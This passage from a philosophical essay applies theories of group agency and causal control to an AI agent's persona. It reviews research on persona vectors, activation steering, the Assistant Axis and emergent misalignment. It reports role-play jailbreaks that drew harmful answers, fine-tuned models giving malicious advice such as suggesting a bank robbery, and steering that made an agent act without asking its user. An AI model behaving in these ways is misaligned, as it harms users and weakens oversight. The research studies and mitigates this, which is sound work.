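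Their results are also limited to deterministic causes. A secretary who carried out nineteen decisions in twenty would not meet the presence condition as they state it. They think extending the account to probabilities is straightforward, though extending their results about exclusion would be more technical.

### What difference-making adds to programming

Pettit later compared programming with difference-making in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. On his account, a property programs for an effect if its actual realiser brings about the effect and any other possible realiser would have done so too. The property makes a difference if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect.

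On these definitions, every difference-maker programs for its effect, but many properties that program for an effect make no difference to it. For example, the exact pattern of votes programs for the sale, and so does the majority's having voted on a rainy day, since the sale would have followed any such vote. Programming for a result is therefore much too weak a condition to be a test of control. Szigeti's objection that programming only supplies information about alternatives is most convincing in cases like these.

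The absence condition also distinguishes the directors' decision from the burglars' profile. The false entries would not have occurred without the decision, whereas revising the profile would not prevent any burglaries. The traits that the profile summarises may well make a difference to the number of burglaries, just as a storm does to the number of broken roofs. But neither the traits nor the storm is an agent that we can blame, which is why List's test for control is limited to an agent's own intentional states.

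### Control variables

Difference-making in this form is either present or absent. But a person can make a difference without having much control. Someone who presses buttons at random in an aircraft cockpit may make a great difference to the flight, but nobody would say that she was flying the plane.

Some philosophers therefore look for control variables. A control variable can take a range of values, and changing its value produces large, specific and systematic changes in the result. For example, each position of a radio's volume dial corresponds to a loudness, and turning the dial further makes the radio louder.

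Suppose the club's committee also sets the asking price. If it decides on £300,000, the secretary advertises the clubhouse at £300,000, and if it decides on £350,000, she advertises it at that price. The committee's decision is a control variable for the price, but the list of members who voted for it isn't, because a different majority could have chosen the same price and the advertisement would be unchanged.

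By this standard, control comes in degrees. If a secretary rounded every price to the nearest £100,000, the committee would have coarse control, and if she added a random sum, its control would be less precise. If she sometimes advertised a lower price because the committee had asked for a higher one, its decision would still affect the price, but the committee could hardly use it to get the price it wanted.

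### If the group has control, do its members lose it?

Szigeti accepts that difference-making may give groups real causal influence, but he thinks it creates a dilemma for their defenders. Many different crowds could have stormed the Bastille in 1789. If the crowd made the difference, then by downwards exclusion the particular people in it did not. He holds that responsibility requires causal control, so the crowd would be responsible for the fall of the Bastille and its members would not, which is the opposite of what List and Pettit wanted.

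The alternative is that the group's state and its members' states both make the difference. List and Menzies allow this when any small change in a higher-level cause's realiser would prevent the effect. Suppose the club could sell the clubhouse only by a unanimous vote. "The committee approved the sale" and "all five members voted for it" would then both meet the two conditions, because one changed vote would stop the sale. But the committee's approval would consist in those five votes. Szigeti argues that in such cases the group has no causal role beyond its members', so blaming the committee would add nothing to blaming the members.

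The dilemma is less severe if we separate what members do from what results. Szigeti, following Pettit, often treats the two together. Ana's willingness made the difference to whether she typed a false date, and the firm's decision made the difference to whether anybody did. These are different effects, so the firm's control over one doesn't exclude Ana's control over the other. Similarly, the majority may exclude the exact pattern of votes as the cause of the sale without depriving Amir of control over how he voted.

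But some of the difficulty remains, because Ana's typing made no difference to whether the accounts were false. If she hadn't typed the dates, Ben would have. If responsibility for an outcome requires making a difference to it, Ana is responsible for her typing but not for the false accounts. Yet few people would excuse a willing clerk on the grounds that somebody else would have done it.

Defenders could reply that Ana is responsible for the accounts even though she didn't make the difference to them. Szigeti acknowledges that some philosophers deny that responsibility requires causal control, and he leaves their challenge for another occasion. But anyone who drops that requirement for clerks needs a reason to keep it for companies. Without one, they also have a weaker case for preferring difference-making to programming, because programming failed for lack of causal influence.

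### Corporations that respond to reasons

In *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)*, Hess (2014) answers the objection that corporations cannot be moral agents because they lack free will. She argues that a corporation acts freely and is responsible for what it does when it acts from its own "actional springs" and its own reasons-responsive mechanisms, and that some corporations do. Actional springs, a term she takes from Haji, are roughly the commitments and aims that move an agent to act. Reasons-responsive mechanisms are processes that can recognise reasons and act on them.

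Her account concerns where an action comes from, and difference-making alone doesn't settle that. Suppose a parent company dictates every resolution of a subsidiary's board, and the subsidiary's staff act only on those resolutions. The resolutions make the difference to what the staff do, but if the resolutions merely pass on the parent's orders, it is hard to see them as expressing any commitment of the subsidiary's own.

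The account is compatibilist, meaning it holds that free will can exist even if earlier events settle everything that happens. List, in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), calls it the most extensive defence of corporate free will he knows of, but objects that it neglects a further condition. His own account requires alternative possibilities.

The disagreement resembles one about Martin Luther, who allegedly said "I can do no other" when the Church's representatives told him to renounce his criticisms. Daniel Dennett treats his refusal as a free choice even if he couldn't have done otherwise, because he was its author. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The same question arises about a company that refuses a profitable contract because of its founding principles.

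Hess's approach still needs an answer to the exclusion problem. If a corporation's mechanism consists of its members' deliberations, a critic can ask why the response belongs to the corporation. Szigeti points out that philosophers who think responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise still describe control as causal. Difference-making could supply the causal part of Hess's account if the corporation's commitments, and not just the opinions of whoever holds office, make the difference to what it does.

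### What each account requires

Applying these accounts to any system starts with one of its higher-level states, such as a decision, policy or intention, and the result that this state may control.

- Programming, in Jackson and Pettit's sense: the state makes it certain or probable that something at a lower level will bring about the result.
- Causal control, as Szigeti understands it: the system itself influences what happens, beyond allowing an observer to predict the result.
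- Difference-making, as List and Menzies define it: in similar circumstances, the result occurs whenever the state is present and doesn't occur when the state is absent. For an agent's control, List requires the state to be one of the agent's intentional states.
- A control variable: changing the state changes the result in large, specific and systematic ways.
- Reasons-responsiveness, in Hess's account: the system acts from its own commitments and aims, through a process of its own that can recognise reasons and act on them.

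## What is a model's persona, and does changing it change what the model does?

If the invoice agent controls whether it backdates, that control presumably comes from its persona, particularly its apparent aversion to fraud. The accounts of control above mostly depend on what would happen if such a state were different. The most useful experiments therefore change a model's persona without changing its weights or prompt, and record its actions as well as its tone.

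### A role, a character or a pattern

Researchers don't agree on what a persona is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, treats it as a role and compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object. A person would pick one and answer truthfully about it, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit some object, and each answer rules out a few more. The paper suggests that characters work the same way. Many remain possible, and the model never commits to one and need not explicitly represent any of them. If this is right, the scrupulous bookkeeper is one of several characters that fit the invoice agent's prompt, and the first few random draws may help determine which of them answers the manager.

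Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict human writing. Post-training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model answers users well, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will change a model, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer in that situation. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

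Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the rest of the model only simulates characters, and only the characters have aims. At the other, the model has its own aims and only plays the part of the Assistant. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. A model trained to hold users' attention might learn to adopt whichever character holds it best, even though none of the characters has that aim. The character would then explain each reply, but not why the model switched to that character.

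One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text written in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model tends to prefer the puzzle, and it completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In fifty variants of the test, the pre-trained model from which Anthropic made Sonnet usually gave heads and tails about equal odds. Either the persona influenced words that weren't its own, or the preference isn't confined to the persona.

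Other researchers look for the persona inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers (the successive stages of the computation) produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations are different for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and moving that point in certain directions changes the character of the answer. On this account, a persona is a position or direction in that space. This account is compatible with the other two, because a pattern of activations might be how a model plays a role or a character. It is also the only one of the three that gives experimenters something to adjust directly.

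### Adding a trait and watching the choices

Chen and colleagues introduced a way of doing this in 2025, using what they called persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. For example, if altruistic answers average (3, 1) and selfish ones (1, 2), the vector for altruism is (2, −1). Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers can then add the vector while the model is writing, which they call steering:

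$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

Here *a* is the activations, *x* is the persona vector and β is the strength of the push. At a strength of 1, activations of (1, 1) become (3, 0). A negative strength pushes away from the trait.

Marks and colleagues report that Chen's group found vectors for evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and making things up, and that adding a vector brought out the matching behaviour. Prompts and training data moved models along these same vectors.

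Steering changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so it comes close to changing the persona alone. But the steering vector also contains anything else that differed between the two sets of answers, and strong steering can make the model incoherent.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested whether a model's choices change along with its words. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, from its answers to fifty moral dilemmas. The model then played the dictator game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when steered towards altruism at a strength of 3. Its explanations also used the word "utility" 0.02 times per answer at that strength, compared with 1.5 times when it was steered away from altruism at a strength of −3.

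Steering worked less well for forgiveness. As Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In a game where the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of about $30. Steering against altruism more strongly than −2 also raised, rather than lowered, the amounts the model offered in two of the games. The altruism vector therefore works as a control variable over only part of its range.

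These were one-off games with imaginary money. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) is closer to the invoice agent's work, because it steered a 35-billion-parameter model that could use tools. The table shows the share of the model's tool calls that went to each use.

| Steering vector | Asking the user | Searching the web | Running code | Reading or writing files | Total calls |
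|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

Steering changed the model's behaviour. An agent that is unsure of an invoice's date can ask the manager or go ahead without asking, and steering pushed the model strongly towards going ahead. But the vectors' names are misleading, because all five mainly increased autonomy, whatever trait they were meant to capture. Even the deference vector made the model ask the user less. The vectors for persistence and risk judgement changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed persistence and risk judgement by 0.52 and 0.40 respectively.

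### The Assistant Axis

Those experiments dealt with single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the chatbot's default persona as a whole. They had each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles while answering 240 questions. In all three, the roles' activations varied most along a direction from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to ordinary professional ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. The default Assistant lay close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the roles.

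Steering the models away from the Assistant persona changed how they described themselves. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model said Alibaba had developed it, while the steered one claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given the requests alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks. The steered models mostly gave a harmless answer to the same question instead of refusing outright. For example, when told to play an eco-extremist, Llama suggested vandalism without steering and boycotts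 with it.

Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the activations stray too far from the Assistant. If the limit is 4, capping moves a model at 1 on the axis back to 4 but leaves a model at 6 alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. They picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the effect might be smaller on new ones. Still, capping changed what the models agreed to do while the weights and prompts stayed the same.

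### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a persona without anyone intending it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Fine-tuning on good advice had no such effect, so the content of the examples mattered. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and this comparison alone doesn't show that a change of persona caused the bad answers.

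Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each one. Ten stood out, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona" because it responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than a tenth of the answers were incoherent.

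The measure was the share of answers to 44 questions that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. This covers more than tone, since recommending a robbery differs in substance from declining to recommend one. It doesn't measure what the same models would do with access to a bank account.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on a similar amount of good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the share to 0.5 per cent.

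The persona selection account explains these results. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, so the training makes the Assistant more like that kind of person. The account also predicts that the effect should disappear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened, although the code was the same. This is some of the best evidence that the model's picture of a character, and not just the text it practises writing, affects how it behaves elsewhere.

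Lindsey, of Anthropic, co-wrote the persona selection paper, the Assistant Axis study and the original work on persona vectors, so findings from other groups carry particular weight. These include the OpenAI study and a replication from Bonn, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), which examined four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with individual features made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

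However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuned models behave badly on some questions and much less so on others. The researchers could partly predict which questions from the model's activations on each one before the fine-tuning. We might expect the bad behaviour to be more uniform if a single bad character had taken over, so the model's earlier dispositions towards each question seem to survive the fine-tuning.

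### Drift within a conversation

A persona can shift during a conversation, even without steering or retraining. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations with each of their open models on each of four subjects, with three frontier models playing the users. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns. The open models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

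A model's distance from its Assistant persona may matter for its conduct. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back towards the Assistant persona. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

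The models seem to have been responding mostly to the user's latest message, which doesn't quite fit the gradual slide that "drift" suggests. That message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found little gradual accumulation in real coding work. The researchers collected 57 long sessions and tested 23 models on a representative one with 1,242 turns. At 12 points they copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an assistant's usual reserve. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 lower than after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler,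 and the drop was generally there early.

The size of the drop depended on the judge. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to all 57 sessions using a newer Claude model, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165, but the five judges disagreed even about the direction of the change, and their pooled estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. The team says it measured a manner of speaking, not an underlying persona. The long session mostly changed the models' style. Their next tool calls were more accurate, probably because the session contained details the task needed, but some models followed simple formatting rules less well in chats without tools.

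Results for personas that a user assigns, such as "you are a retired nurse", are more worrying. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *PICon* (2026) asked persona agents the same questions again in a fresh session, and one system averaged 0.92 for consistency while another averaged 0.31. Removing the random sampling and shuffling the questions left the better system at 0.95 and lowered the worse one to 0.15, so chance wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency.

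A persona can reasonably shift, since people change too. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) assigned personas to eight models, put them through scripted life events and had them retake a personality questionnaire. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores moved by an average of 0.157 after an event and some reflection on it, compared with 0.051 without an event. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.100 and 0.064. A bereaved person might well answer such questions differently, but we can't tell from the study whether a persona changed for a good reason or because of a cue in the text.

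### From one version to the next

A firm that keeps its invoice agent for years will probably change the underlying model several times. There is much less evidence on whether the agent's persona stays consistent through such updates, and *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) said the question had received limited attention.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) offers a rough measure. It scored models on 40 personality traits and, for each trait, took the largest gap between any two versions in the same family. The average gap was 0.26 for three versions of ChatGPT, 0.13 for Google's Gemini models and 0.13 for Anthropic's models. OpenAI released its three versions closer together than the other companies did, so the passage of time doesn't explain ChatGPT's larger gap. These scores describe default personality and don't measure choices like the invoice agent's.

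Resistance to drift doesn't seem to pass reliably from one version to the next either. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. When they added newer models in September 2026, Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 barely drifted.

Some of the structure underlying personas may be more durable. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma 2 before and after post-training and found that personas varied along nearly the same main dimensions. This fits the claim that models acquire their range of characters in pre-training. But a few thousand bad examples easily corrupted GPT-4o, which shows that a persona can keep its place in that range and still lose its values. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of traits would carry over to other models or survive fine-tuning. It also found that the standard method yields no usable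 vector for some traits, although borrowing one from a related, fine-tuned model sometimes worked.

### Is a direction a value?

Steering shows that a pattern of activations can produce a kind of conduct, but not that it does so in ordinary use. A surgeon can make a patient's arm rise by stimulating the brain, and we learn little from this about why the patient usually raises it. Removing a pattern is better evidence. Wang and colleagues suppressed bad behaviour that fine-tuning had already caused, and Lu and colleagues prevented harmful answers that jailbreaks would otherwise have drawn out. The conduct in those cases did depend on the pattern, though whether that amounts to control in Pettit's sense remains open.

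It is harder to say that the pattern is a value. Someone who values forgiveness forgives people as well as talking about it, but Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector often changed only what the model said. The Assistant Axis isn't simply a scale of harmlessness either, because an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant on it, yet models playing the demon give more harmful answers. The toxic persona feature is active even when GPT-4o processes a villain's lines in somebody else's story, so it may represent the fact that a villain is speaking rather than any aim of the model's own. A supporter of the persona selection account could reply that this distinction disappears when the model writes all its answers as the villain, because the villain's aims then guide those answers. I would give this reply more weight if experiments had shown steered models acting consistently on those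 aims in a wide range of tasks, which they haven't so far.

The evidence also doesn't show that a persona is one thing. In the Assistant Axis study, it took between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70 per cent of the variation among roles, and the axis is only the largest of them. OpenAI's ten features produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. Sun and Zhang found that a model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism from others were partly separate. Lu and colleagues add that some of the Assistant's character may be stored in the weights in ways that activations don't reveal, and that treating that character as a single straight line is probably a mistake.

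Even if a model's persona were perfectly unified, we would still have to decide how to count personas. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity a language model's mental states would belong to, if it has any. The candidates include the model itself and the model as it runs in a single conversation. They add the persona within one conversation and the persona of the model as a whole, and conclude that neither of these two can easily be dismissed. One reason they give for why the answer matters is responsibility, since we blame individuals for what they do and not for what others do. Suppose one copy of the invoice agent refuses to backdate and another complies. If each conversation has its own persona, there are two personas and only one did wrong. If the model as a whole has one persona, that persona both refused and complied.

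## Does the argument about groups carry over from weights to persona?

A firm can control its accounts even though clerks type every entry, because its policy ensures that some clerk will type what the firm has decided. Someone could defend the invoice agent's control in the same way, by arguing that although arithmetic on the weights produces every word of a refusal, the agent's aversion to fraud ensures that some computation or other will produce one. The argument can start from List's parallel between groups and machines. He notes that both combine information from several sources and revise their beliefs in response. But he leaves a detailed comparison of their internal workings for further investigation, and the argument depends on those details.

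### Matching the parts

| In the firm | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The policy of recording true dates | The persona's aversion to fraud |
| What the clerks do to carry out the policy | The computation on the weights and the prompt, including the random draws |
| The entry that Ana types | The words of one particular refusal |
| If Ana hadn't typed the true date, Ben would have | If this computation hadn't led to a refusal, another would have |

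The clerks correspond to the computation, not to the weights alone, because the weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it on some text.

An agent is also different from the state through which it acts. A company controls its clerks by adopting a policy and having managers carry it out, but the policy itself doesn't control them. Similarly, the invoice agent might control its entries through its aversion to fraud, but the aversion is not an agent. The word "persona" makes this distinction unclear because it can mean either a character, which might be an agent, or the character's traits, which can't be agents.

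### Jackson and Pettit's three conditions

Higher-level properties that meet Jackson and Pettit's conditions produce nothing themselves. We can check whether the aversion to fraud is such a property by comparing it with the computation behind a single refusal.

The aversion meets the first condition because it could cause something only if the computation did. An aversion that never affected the scores for the next token could not lead to a refusal, just as a policy that every employee ignored could not change the accounts.

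The second condition is that the aversion doesn't help to cause the computation, in the way that striking a match helps to cause a flame. Whether the aversion meets this condition depends on which part of the computation we mean. Steering works because changing the activations at one layer changes what the later layers do. So if the aversion is a pattern at a middle layer, it helps to cause the later layers' work and fails the condition there. But it doesn't produce the activations at its own layer. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the first measured honesty. The lists (3, 1) and (3, 7) would then be equally honest, just as different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. The honesty consists in the activations rather than causing them, so it meets the condition in relation to them.

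The aversion also meets the third condition, which is that it doesn't act together with the computation as a joint cause. The firm's standing instructions might describe a scrupulous bookkeeper, and those words do combine with the weights to produce the scores, much as oxygen combines with a flame. But the words only set up the persona. The model has the aversion once it processes them, and the aversion adds no further number to the arithmetic.

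On Jackson and Pettit's account, then, the aversion isn't efficacious, but it can still be relevant if it programs for the refusal. The invoice agent is more like the square peg than the flask of boiling water. The flask's many molecules are all there at once, whereas the peg touches the board at only a few points but would still have stuck at any other angle. The agent likewise runs one computation at a time, and the same weights and text give essentially the same scores each time. Its alternatives lie in other circumstances, such as a different phrasing of the request or a different opening word. The aversion programs for refusal if the agent would also refuse in those circumstances, whatever computation they led to.

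### Two counterfactuals and seven tests

Programming turned out to be too weak a test of control, so the aversion also has to make the difference to whether the agent refuses. Suppose researchers test this with the software set to always take the top-scoring token, which removes chance for now. The manager asks for the December date in three different phrasings, and the agent refuses each time. The researchers then steer the same model away from honesty, and it complies with all three. They also give the first phrasing to a different model trained to have a similar character, and that model refuses.

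| Possible cause of the original refusal | Presence condition | Absence condition |
|---|---|---|
| The aversion to fraud | Met | Met |
| The exact activations that followed the first phrasing | Met | Fails: the other phrasings led to different activations, and the agent still refused |
| The first phrasing | Fails: the steered model complied with it | Fails: the agent refused the other phrasings too |
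| The agent's weights | Fails: the same weights complied when steered | Fails: a model with other weights refused |

In these invented results, the aversion is the only difference-maker of the four. It excludes the exact activations as the cause, just as the majority excluded the exact pattern of votes in the committee example. List and Menzies take such cases to support the causal autonomy of some higher-level properties, which the exclusion principle had seemed to threaten.

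Real results could easily be less tidy. The steered model might still have refused because the firm's instructions forbid changes to dates, or because training had taught it to refuse any request containing the word "backdate". The aversion would then have been present in the original agent but made no difference to the refusal, like the contraceptive pills the man took. Or any small change in the activations might have reversed the refusal. The exact activations would then meet the absence condition as well, and by the reasoning that Szigeti applies to groups, the aversion would have no causal role beyond theirs.

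Wang and colleagues ran both halves of this test on another trait by adding and subtracting the toxic persona feature. But they measured answers to questions, and an invoice agent's tool calls might not follow the same pattern.

### Many computations, one refusal

The best reason for carrying the argument over is that a persona, like a policy, can stay the same while almost everything beneath it changes. If a refusal has twenty places where either of two words would do, it has over a million possible wordings, and the agent leaves the invoice alone in all of them. An explanation that cited the exact wording would omit that the others would have had the same result.

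The weights can also change. Two training runs on the same examples end with different weights if they start from different random numbers, and a developer can train both models to be courteous and honest. Lu and colleagues found broadly similar default characters in models from three companies, so a firm that replaced one model with another might still have an agent with much the same character.

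List generalises this by saying agency is multiply realisable, meaning different materials can support it. He distinguishes biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in companies. He borrows the computer scientist Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations carried out by people.

List also gives a test for which level of an AI system matters for causal control. He asks whether it is always better to explain the system's actions by its low-level states or sometimes better to cite what it represents and aims at, where a better explanation is one that fits the evidence more closely, is more informative or is simpler. In the human case he follows the philosopher John Campbell, who holds that psychological states are control variables for what people do and that the physical level contains none.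 We can change whether someone votes for a proposal by giving her an argument, but no one has found a single nerve cell to adjust that would change her vote. The same seems true of individual weights. It is less clearly true of activations, since researchers can sometimes change a model's conduct fairly systematically by steering its activations along a particular direction. A defender of the persona can say that such a direction *is* the persona, described at a lower level, but it might also be something narrower.

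### The system and the machine that runs it

If the invoice agent controls its choices, something must have that control, and it can hardly be the server in the data centre. List considers the same problem for free will, which he defines partly by causal control. It seems absurd that a smartphone could acquire free will because its owner installed an app. He answers that free will would belong to the whole AI system, meaning the choice-making agent that the computer and its software implement. Similarly, people say that a person has free will, not that her brain does, although she couldn't choose without one.

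This also weakens the earlier point that someone could work out the agent's reply with pencil, paper and dice. The person doing the calculations would play the same role as the server. Even if she never thought about bookkeeping, the system she was running could still be averse to fraud.

List's answer doesn't show that the persona is the bearer. A false date reaches the accounts only through the wrapper and the accounting software, so the system that controls the accounts is larger than the model. On the most natural reading of his view, the aversion to fraud would be one of that system's states, just as the policy is one of the company's states. He does allow for systems that act only when prompted, and compares them to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant. So the invoice agent could be a single agent that is active in short bursts, rather than a new one for every request.

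### Weights cannot refuse

One reason Szigeti doubts that a group controls its members is that they are free to refuse. Ana's choice to type the date seems enough to explain her typing, without adding that the firm controlled it.

Weights make no choices, so nothing in an AI agent corresponds to Ana's choices. The argument against group control assumes that a group's members control what they do, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no members. The exclusion principle still applies, but Szigeti's worry that a group's control would take away its members' control does not. If the aversion to fraud makes the difference to a refusal, it excludes only a particular run of arithmetic, and we don't need to preserve the arithmetic's control because we don't hold arithmetic responsible.

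Because an AI agent has no members, it is also easier to show that its attitudes are its own. A company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, so one might suspect that they are just the sum of those attitudes. List and Pettit needed formal results about voting to answer this suspicion. An AI system's attitudes don't supervene on anybody's. Its designers and operators influence them causally, but List points out that causing an attitude is different from constituting it. He compares the designers to parents, who shape a child without being responsible for everything the adult does.

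But a company's members give it abilities that an AI agent has to get some other way. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge what it does by giving it reasons. When an auditor objects to a firm's treatment of a sale, she talks to people who understand the objection. One of List's referees suggested that a group might be conversable only because its members are, in which case an AI system would have no source for the capacity. List replies that conversability is also multiply realisable and that an AI system would need a different mechanism for it. He doesn't claim that any system has one yet. His reply shows that the lack of members is no barrier in principle, but a defender of the invoice agent still has to find the mechanism, whereas a defender of the firm can point to the finance manager.

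### Nobody takes over after a bad start

A language model has no counterpart to the manager who noticed that Ana was ill and gave her invoices to Ben. Suppose that the agent's reply opens with "I can't" with probability 0.40, "I'm afraid" with 0.30, "Sorry" with 0.25 and "Done" with 0.05, and that the first three all lead to a refusal. If engineers blocked "I can't", the other probabilities would grow in proportion, and the agent would still refuse 92 per cent of the time (0.55/0.60). To this extent, one refusal can replace another. But if the model samples "Done", no other part of it reassigns the task, and the answer will probably continue as it started.

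This matters less to programming than it may seem. When a uranium atom fails to decay, no other atom decays to compensate, yet a gram of uranium still makes radiation almost certain. Likewise, an aversion programs for refusals if it makes them probable, even if it can't make up for a failure to refuse.

It matters more to control. A company that discovers a false entry can correct it and discipline whoever made it, and Pettit's reply to companies that plead helplessness depends on their being able to set up such arrangements. Within a single answer, a persona can set up safeguards only through what it writes next. It may recover if the model writes a few words of compliance and then retracts them. Otherwise the firm has to provide the safeguard, for example by having the wrapper reject any instruction that changes a date. The accounts would then be right because of the wrapper's rule rather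 than the aversion.

Szigeti would say that the contrast gives the group too much credit. Philosophers sometimes imagine a hidden device that would force an agent to act if she hesitated, and he denies that a group's program works like that. This is a fair point about the clerks, since nothing forces them to take over. But it leaves out the manager, who looks for a replacement because the directors have made a decision, and the model has nothing that plays her role.

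### One set of weights, many characters

The weights that are running the invoice agent might also be running a sarcastic poet for another customer, so the weights alone can't realise the invoice agent's persona. The realiser has to include the prompt and, strictly speaking, the agent's own earlier words.

A company's members can also belong to other groups. Ana, for example, keeps the books at work and sings in a choir in the evening. But the choir and the firm have different members, rules and officers, and it is usually clear which of them she is acting for. Two agents on the same model may differ only in a few paragraphs of instructions. Perrier and Bennett argue that this makes it difficult to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent from the model beneath it. They require that we can identify an agent and tell it apart from its surroundings, that it persists within and across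 sessions, and that its description and actions are coherent. People meet such requirements through their bodies and the unity of their minds. Companies, which have neither, rely on stable institutions such as the law. Perrier and Bennett think nothing guarantees that agents built on language models will meet these requirements.

The firm could supply some of what is missing by giving the invoice agent a name, a lasting memory, its own login to the accounting system and a log of every action. These would help an auditor tell which agent changed a date, but they wouldn't make the agent's character more stable.

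The harder problem is that the manager's message is part of the prompt, so it helps realise the agent's persona while the agent responds to it. A customer's letter may persuade a firm to change its mind, but it doesn't become part of the firm. Perrier and Bennett observe that filling an agent's prompt with different material can alter its core properties in a way that doesn't happen to ordinary agents. They also describe how a model can give less weight to earlier features of a prompt as the prompt grows, so a long exchange might weaken the instructions that set up the persona.

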